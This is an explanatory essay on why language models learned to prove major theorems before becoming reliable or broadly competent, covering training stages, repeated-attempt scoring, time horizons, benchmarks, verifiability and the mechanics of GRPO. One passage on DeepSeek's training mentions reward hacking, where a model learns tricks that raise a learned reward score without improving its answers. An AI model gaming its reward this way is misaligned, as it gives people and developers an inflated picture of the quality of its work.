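# Why language models learned to reason before they became reliable and broadly useful

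## Training, reliability and breadth: the terms needed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns which pieces tend to follow which from a very large amount of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since 2024, developers have also trained the models to reason, which in this field means working through a problem in writing before answering it. The resulting abilities are very uneven.

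Two events in November 2026 illustrate this unevenness. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the independent checking programs they used.

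Four days after the proof appeared, Google DeepMind published a test of elementary questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them (there are four). Another is what colour the third letter of each word is in a picture of a neon sign. Models from several companies get these wrong, according to Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*.

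The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of 18 models with 92.4% of families, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The Claude model that worked on the proof may not be the one that was tested, so the comparison is between what one generation of models can and cannot do.

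Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong, so the exam is a collection of known weak spots, not a fair sample of easy questions. People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while Astra scored 97.8%. So which questions the models get wrong is odder than how many they get wrong. A person who can contribute to number theory learned to count mugs decades earlier, but models acquired the two abilities in roughly the reverse order. Describing that order exactly requires a few terms.

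### How developers make a reasoning model

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text, usually with computer code and often with images, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, so the penalty for a probability of one in a thousand is about ten times the penalty for one in two.

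After trillions of such adjustments, the developers have a base model. It has picked up some knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and contract law without being taught them directly, because that knowledge helps it predict the next word in texts about them. But it has no settled tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because exam papers list one question after another.

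Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to respond to requests. Developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model on them by the same next-token method used in pretraining. Many also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model toward the kind they prefer. This stage uses far less data than pretraining, and it mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge while adding little new knowledge. The result is the kind of assistant the public first met in ChatGPT.

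A reasoning model needs one more stage, reinforcement learning. Here the model has no text to imitate. It attempts a problem, often many times over, and training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely in future. Much of this work uses checkable tasks, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must pass certain tests, because a program can then do the marking; the name for the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No human has to write out the ideal solution. The model stumbles on ways of working that lead to right answers, and training strengthens them. (Real training schedules are messier than this outline, and developers mix and repeat the stages.)

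Researchers use "reasoning" to mean the intermediate steps a model writes on the way to an answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model that answers directly has to produce 408 without writing any steps, while a reasoning model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. The steps serve as a scratchpad because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. A longer answer also means more computation spent on the problem, and the model can go back and correct mistakes in its earlier steps.

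Extra reasoning helps most on problems that can be broken into steps. Kelly and colleagues found that it raised scores much less on questions of visual perception than on questions of text and symbols, which makes sense if models have trouble seeing the objects in an image rather than counting them. This uneven record needs explaining whether or not the reasoning counts as thought.

An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Software around the model carries out each action the model outputs and adds the result to the model's input as text.

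### Two senses of breadth

People can mean two different things when they call a model "broad", and the history looks different depending on which they mean.

Breadth can mean the range of subjects on which a model has some information. Language models had this kind of breadth before they learned to reason, because pretraining includes text on nearly everything. Base models from before the first ChatGPT could already write a passable paragraph on medieval farming or the rules of cricket.

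In its other sense, the one used from here on, breadth is the range of different kinds of work that a model does competently. A model that has read every bookkeeping manual may still not do what a bookkeeper does, such as notice that an invoice is missing, work out who probably has it, and remember that this client always pays late. Breadth of this kind lagged. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them in more than 50 industries. Developers have released stronger models since that report came out in July 2026, so the figure is better evidence that breadth lagged than of how far it lags now.

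### What reliability means

Software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Two identical requests can therefore produce different written steps and different answers, and a single test score doesn't show this variation.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, following a long-standing practice in aviation and nuclear engineering. Consistency means doing the same thing when given the same task again under the same conditions. Robustness means continuing to work when something incidental changes, so an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". Predictability means that the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. If it reports 80% confidence on a batch of tasks, it should get about 80% of them right, and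 it should be less confident on the tasks it goes on to fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, concerns how much damage a failure does. The paper leaves safety out of its overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

Following the first three of these, a reliable model is one that succeeds every time on the tasks it can do, including when someone rewords them, and that signals when it is likely to fail. A model can meet this definition without being able to do many tasks, just as a pocket calculator is highly reliable but cannot write a letter. Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability does not by itself make AI systems more reliable, so evaluators have to measure the two separately.

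### Counting successes over repeated attempts

The most common score, pass@1, is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. Two other scores, with confusingly similar names, use k attempts at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. Each score for a whole test is the average of the corresponding probability over its tasks.

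Two hypothetical models show why the distinction matters. Model A solves each task on half its attempts. Model B always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest on half its attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 94% | 65% |
| pass^4 | 6% | 35% |

Models A and B have the same usual score, but they differ when each task is attempted repeatedly. A has a 50% chance of success on every task, so over four attempts it fails a given task every time with probability 0.5^4, about 6%, and succeeds every time with the same probability. B always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest, as A does. The tasks B always solves count in full toward both pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k), while those it never solves count toward neither.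 The gap between the models widens as k grows. A's pass@k approaches 100% and its pass^k approaches zero, while B's scores approach two thirds and one third.

Whether A or B is the better model depends on whether its answers can be checked. If a program can easily tell right answers from wrong ones, A is better, because its owner can run it repeatedly and keep the attempt that works. Mathematics with a proof checker is close to this situation. Alpöge needed only one valid proof, and failed attempts did no harm beyond the resources they used. If nobody is going to check the work, B is much safer, provided that someone knows which third of the tasks it does well. Part of the contrast between the Riemann hypothesis and the coffee mugs comes from how success was judged, since the first needed only one success and the exam required sixteen out of sixteen.

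Real models seem to partly resemble B. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If every answer had carried the same 2.2% risk of error, Astra would have got all sixteen right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

### Time horizon

The scores above treat all tasks alike. A time horizon also accounts for difficulty, measured by how long each task takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the method and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve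 that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

The curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of task length, which comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a model with h at four hours and b equal to 1. Its chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks of one hour. The smaller b is, the further the 80% horizon lies below the 50% one, so a model can have an impressive headline figure and still be dependable only on short jobs.

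A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern matches Model B almost exactly.

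METR also does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A horizon measured on software tasks applies only to software, so it does not measure breadth. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it notes that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

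### The question and five answers to it

There are five main explanations for why language models learned to reason well enough to help prove famous theorems before they became reliable or competent at most kinds of work. A person can accept more than one of these explanations.

The most familiar explanation for why reasoning came first is how answers are graded in training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so models improved fastest in mathematics and code and more slowly at work that takes human judgement to assess.

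Another explanation is that people write down their arguments in great detail but very little of what they see, handle or know from doing a job, so a model trained mainly on text learns much less about those things.

Some researchers think the main obstacle to usefulness is that models don't keep learning after training. A new employee is often not much use in the first week but becomes valuable over months of correction and practice, whereas a deployed model does not retain what it learned from the previous day's work.

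Reliability may also simply take longer to develop. On this account, occasional success at any skill comes well before consistent success, and long tasks lengthen the delay because one bad step can ruin the whole task.

Supporters of the fifth explanation dispute part of the premise. They argue that models have been getting better at nearly everything together, and that the progress looks lopsided mostly because people compare models with humans, who find counting mugs easy and number theory hard.

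## What models could do well, and what lagged, from 2022 to December 2026

### Fluent models that could not add

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could explain photosynthesis or write a passable sonnet, but it often got long sums wrong. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, recalls that as late as 2023 AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. His essay is about what mathematicians should do now that such systems resolve major open questions.

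Addition is awkward for a program that writes from left to right. 4,738 + 5,261 is 9,999, but adding one to the last digit of either number changes every digit of the answer, to 10,000. A model that answers straight away has to work out all the carrying before it writes the first digit. ChatGPT could state the rule for carrying, which appears in many textbooks, and still fail to apply it.

In 2022, researchers at Google gave language models a few worked examples with the steps written out. The models then wrote out their own steps, and Google's PaLM model more than tripled its score on a set of school maths problems. But nobody had yet trained PaLM to reach right answers this way, and it still got more than two in five of the problems wrong.

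In 2023, models could talk fluently about difficult reasoning problems and simple errands, but they were behind people at both. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews many comparisons between models and people, including two from late 2023. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Guessing would have scored 25%. GAIA consists of questions that are simple for people but require looking things up and combining the results. People scored 92%, and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%.

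### From competition problems to open problems

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model available to the public. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, an exam for strong American school mathematicians, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, and a paper that explained the method. Reinforcement learning had raised an early version's AIME score from about 16% to 71%. By then a newer OpenAI model, o3, had scored 87.7% on GPQA, well above the experts' score.

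The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, offers a cleaner comparison because its problems are new each year. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard, with 28 points out of 42. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. According to Margondai and colleagues, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points a year later, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. An internal OpenAI model also reached gold-medal standard that summer.

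Unlike Olympiad problems, open problems are not known to have fairly short solutions, and models began to solve famous ones only in 2026. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In August OpenAI announced ten proofs on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires). In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

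Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred results at once. Williams puts the number at 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts it at 377. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. That is a small share of the total, but computer-checked proofs rule out sign errors, and only some of the October results came with such a proof.

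The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof lets mathematicians put the tightest possible limit on the error when they predict how many primes lie below a given number. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

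Four days later OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. Decades of research had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and that outside researchers have since re-proved the result. The November paper adds a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

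These results needed very different amounts of human help. Most of the October ones came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months, guiding it repeatedly, as Torres notes in summarising *Quanta Magazine*'s report. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean volunteers could certify it in a day because they did not have to understand it. According to the Lean community blog, they only had to confirm that the code proves the statement experts had already vetted and that every step is valid.

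The models are uneven even within mathematics. Litt wrote in September that they arguably still did worse than mathematicians at building theories, asking questions and explaining results.

### Office work up to January 2026

Agents also improved at office work, from a lower starting point. TheAgentCompany, a test first published in 2024, puts agents in a simulated software firm where they must browse, write code and message colleagues. The best agents in Margondai and colleagues' review completed about 30% of its 175 tasks. How well agents did compared with people depended heavily on the length of the job. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared agents with human experts on research engineering. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

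Two tests from autumn 2025 give very different impressions of how far agents had come. For GDPval, an OpenAI test, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks and compared the results without knowing which came from a model. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

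Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while many of the freelance projects are long jobs in design, video or architecture, where a client would reject work with one obvious flaw. Developers released stronger models for more than a year after that 2.5% result, so it describes the gap only as of late 2025.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, looked for a pattern in how agents fail at this sort of work. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training material to AI developers. In their test, the agent works as a customer-support employee at a simulated online shop for computer parts, with databases of customers, products, orders and support tickets. People with experience of that job wrote the 150 tasks, and a language model judged the answers against detailed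 criteria written by people. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

After reading through the failures, the researchers sorted them into five levels.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Call the right software function with the right inputs | When the task concerned customers in the gold tier, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID |
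| 2. Planning | Break the job into steps that work in order | Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium searched the orders for a recalled product without first looking up its product ID |
| 3. Adaptability | Try something else when a step fails | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database had "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards |
| 4. Groundedness | Stick to the facts it has | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024 when the task gave the year as 2025 |
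| 5. Common-sense reasoning | Infer what nobody has spelled out | GPT-5 did not recognise a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived |

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels, tool use and planning. In its summary, Surge AI places GPT-4o at the planning level and describes even simple jobs for such models as "a roll of the dice". Stronger models had largely mastered both, so their failures were mostly at the last two levels, especially common sense.

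Part of this ordering comes from the sequence of steps in a task. An agent that enters the wrong customer ID never gets far enough to misread the customer's message, so a weak model's poor common sense stays hidden. Common sense may therefore not develop last, but the study does show that mistakes of inference remain after a model has learned to operate the software, and that they then cause most of its failures.

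Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as an inflection point that made many much harder coding problems feasible. Yet GPT-5.2 failed two in five customer-support tasks.

### Examples of failure that no longer hold

The failed sums of 2023 are outdated evidence of what language models can't do. Within two years, models were winning Olympiad gold. The GPQA gap closed about a year after researchers measured it. Agents' scores have also risen substantially on GAIA, a test of simple errands on which GPT-4 scored 15%. By late 2025, the leading models rarely made the mistake of entering "gold" as a customer ID, though weak models still did.

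Margondai and colleagues find that where models have overtaken experts, they have usually gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one or two years. This speed is partly due to the tests themselves, because once a test is public, developers can aim at it and its answers can leak into training data. For instance, when models were given only the description of a bug from a well-known set, they could often name the faulty file, and they did so far more often for projects in that set than for others. This suggests that they were relying on memory, and models that match experts on a test can still trail them in practice. The Olympiad results don't have this problem because the questions were new.

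### Pictures and household chores

Looking carefully at pictures remained a serious weakness for models in 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a test of things that people cannot see at a glance but can work out in about half a minute. One task is to follow a rope through all its crossings and list the labels along it. Another is to count the patches of cloth whose outline matches a template. The 85 images look like photographs, but a program laid out the underlying shapes, so the researchers know the exact answers.

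Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, scored 3.5%.

Extra reasoning hardly helped. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%, the same as when the researchers left out the picture. Its highest reasoning setting cost nearly a hundred times as much per image and raised the score only to 10.6%. On path-following tasks, models usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none got a whole path right. If the failures had come from small errors building up, the early steps would have been mostly correct.

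A model can also write a program to analyse the image. When Zhang and colleagues allowed this, three agents scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. They did best at comparing shapes, which a program can measure, but none could count the loops in a tangle. The programs often wrongly marked shadows or rough textures as edges. The agents sometimes drew the faulty result over the picture without noticing that it was wrong. Each question took an agent 12 to 15 minutes.

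The test has only five images per kind of task and three human participants, so small differences between models mean little, but chance cannot explain an 85-point gap. Newer models may have narrowed it. GPT-6.2 Astra did well in November on the easier visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, though that exam does not require the same sustained looking.

Household work is further behind than office work. Robots had a 12% success rate on real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. A robot can fail because of its hands or motors as well as its software, so the language model is only one possible cause.

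### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies now delegate much of their own research to agents, so they have a record of how well agents do real work. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

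Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. The lower figure is surprising because models do so well on coding tests. A likely reason is that this code has to run fast on particular hardware as part of a huge existing system, so code that gives the right output can still be useless.

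OpenAI described how it makes such estimates in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable.

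The method could overstate the agents' success in two ways. Vague jobs are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, which the count excludes. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise as they learn what agents are good at, even if the models don't improve. OpenAI itself warned that the mix of tasks may have changed. The spread between 79% and 25% is therefore stronger evidence that agents perform unevenly than the doubling since March is that they have improved.

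Researchers who use these agents have mixed views of them. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the report sampled, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's data. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark put the best models' 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares estimates for the same models. The exact ratio is doubtful because METR treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable and because some of the tasks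 researchers delegate may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon longer than a day.

### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Success rates do not show the flaws in work that a model finishes. Before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 launched publicly in November, Mollick gave it a series of large, loosely specified jobs, described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). One was to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. Mollick could find no public instructions for this. Fable analysed the code of the keyboard's two control apps to work out how to change the key colours and detect turns of its knob, then wrote six playable games, all at the first attempt.

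Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, also asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of attention a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties and produced the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had submitted it. But Mollick stopped the trial before any customers could pay, partly out of concern that they would get poor value, so the trial didn't test whether Fable could run the business it had planned.

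The weaknesses were clearest in the third job, recreating a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors in it. The first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. When told to make something beautiful, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them.

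These were one person's informal trials, with no scoring and no comparison group. Mollick concludes that the unevenness no longer comes from simple errors or invented facts. That fits the problems in these trials, but it is too strong as a general claim, because models still did poorly on coffee mugs and neon signs that month. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not found any of them itself. Mollick could not always tell whether the model's taste or the instructions were to blame.

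## First explanation: models improve fastest where answers can be checked automatically

Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a program can mark, but they have only weaker methods for everything else. Volunteers could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day because a computer checked every step, whereas no program could have detected that Fable's first version of the Auden course was dull. Supporters of the checking explanation think this difference in what can be checked explains most of the unevenness in models' abilities.

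Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, is the best-known advocate of this view. *Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. At that time, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether a programmer could write out the rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now developers set an objective and training searches for a model that meets it, so the best predictor is whether software can tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

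In Karpathy's terms, a model can practise a task if it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each one. Otherwise its skill has to come from imitating people or from other training that happens to help. In November 2025, a year before the Riemann proof, Karpathy expected models to improve rapidly at mathematics and code, possibly surpassing the best experts, and more slowly at creative work, strategy and tasks that need context and common sense. Models had already reached Olympiad gold by then, so the prediction had some evidence behind it, but the part about mathematics has held up very well.

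### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work at Google on writing out the steps, made a similar case in July 2025. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test.

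Preparation can make a task easier to check. Anyone can mark a competition problem using an answer key, and a computer can mark code using a good set of tests.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is loose, since verifiability has no unit of measurement. Wei names five conditions that make a task good to train on, and the table applies them to four examples. A unit test is a short program that runs one part of a larger program and checks the output.

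| Wei's condition | Proof in Lean | Code with unit tests | Essay | Decision to open a second shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly | No, readers differ | Partly: profit matters, but so does risk |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | Usually | Not if a person reads it | No, it takes months or years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with software as the judge | No, the owner can try only one option |
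| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Only if the tests are thorough | Loosely | Loosely, because luck matters too |
| It is easy to rank solutions | No, a proof is valid or it isn't | Partly, by speed or tests passed | Roughly | Roughly, and only afterwards |

The proof clearly fails only the last condition, and Wei says that averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples gives a graded score. How well the proof meets the other conditions depends on Lean. A proof in ordinary language needs an expert reader, which makes it more like the essay. The shop decision meets none of the conditions fully. Wei thinks the conditions matter because they determine how fast a model can learn. Quick and accurate marking allows many adjustments to the model, with a lot of information in each.

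Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. As Wei also notes, such benchmarks rarely become popular. An automatically marked benchmark also needs little change to become a training task. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, complains that developers build tasks very similar to the benchmarks and train on those, so high scores are weaker evidence of ability at other work.

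A fairer comparison would keep the model the same and change only the training. OpenAI came close to this when it used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1. Patel and Kourabi (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that the gains were largest in areas with checkable answers. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI kept the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining.

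In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Ord separates proving a statement from working out which statements are worth proving. By August 2026 models could prove important results, but Ord found very little evidence that they could ask good questions. There was no good benchmark for that skill and no good reward to train it with. This difference within one subject fits the checking explanation, as does Litt's opinion that models were worse at asking questions than at proving things. But without a benchmark, nobody knows how large the gap is.

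### How RLVR changes a model

One of the most widely used methods of RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains in detail. The method compares each answer with a group of other answers to the same question. One round works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to a question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with an answer key, and in coding it runs tests. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
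3. The training software subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the marks vary. This gives the answer's "advantage".
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

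In symbols, A = (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's mark, m is the group's average and s is its standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Each correct answer gets three times the weight of each wrong one, but there are three times as many wrong answers, so the two groups have equal total weight.

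*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for calculating the advantage of each correct answer. It is the square root of the number wrong divided by the number right, here √(6/2), or 1.73. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage rises to √7, or 2.65, so rare successes get a lot of weight. That helps if the model has found a good method, but not if it made a lucky guess. The program checks only the final answer, so both get the same weight.

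DeepSeek first used the method on a base model, without showing it any worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At five minutes an answer, marking them by hand would take more than 200 people a year. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the AIME at the end of training, somewhat above the score DeepSeek first reported. It also began to write much longer answers and go back over its own steps without being told to.

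DeepSeek chose the questions for R1's reasoning training largely by how easily the answers could be checked. The training set had about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding competition questions, 8,000 bug-fixing problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's previous model.

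Writing was even harder to check, so DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which replies people would prefer and used its scores as the reward. But the longer a model trains on such scores, the more it tends to learn tricks that raise the scores without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

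Between two intermediate versions of R1, DeepSeek added reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, while the score on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to everyday requests, rose by less than six points. How far such training carries over to other work remains disputed, but here most of the improvement was on the kind of task DeepSeek had trained on.

### Why the last failures are hard to train away

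If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, each one has the average mark and therefore an advantage of zero. The model learns nothing from such a group because no answer scored better than another. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) takes its title from this problem.

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the group's standard deviation also sets the strength of the adjustment. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.50 when four are correct, 0.43 when two are, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none are. A model therefore learns most from questions it gets right about half the time.

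This means that removing a model's last few failures takes a lot of compute. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with a success and a failure | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | about 100 |
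| 99.9% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

At a success rate of 99%, twelve out of thirteen groups contain only correct answers, and the model learns nothing from them. Someone who sends the finished model a thousand such requests will still get about ten failures. Training gives a failure a heavy weight (−2.65 if it is the only one in its group), but only if the model produces that failure during training.

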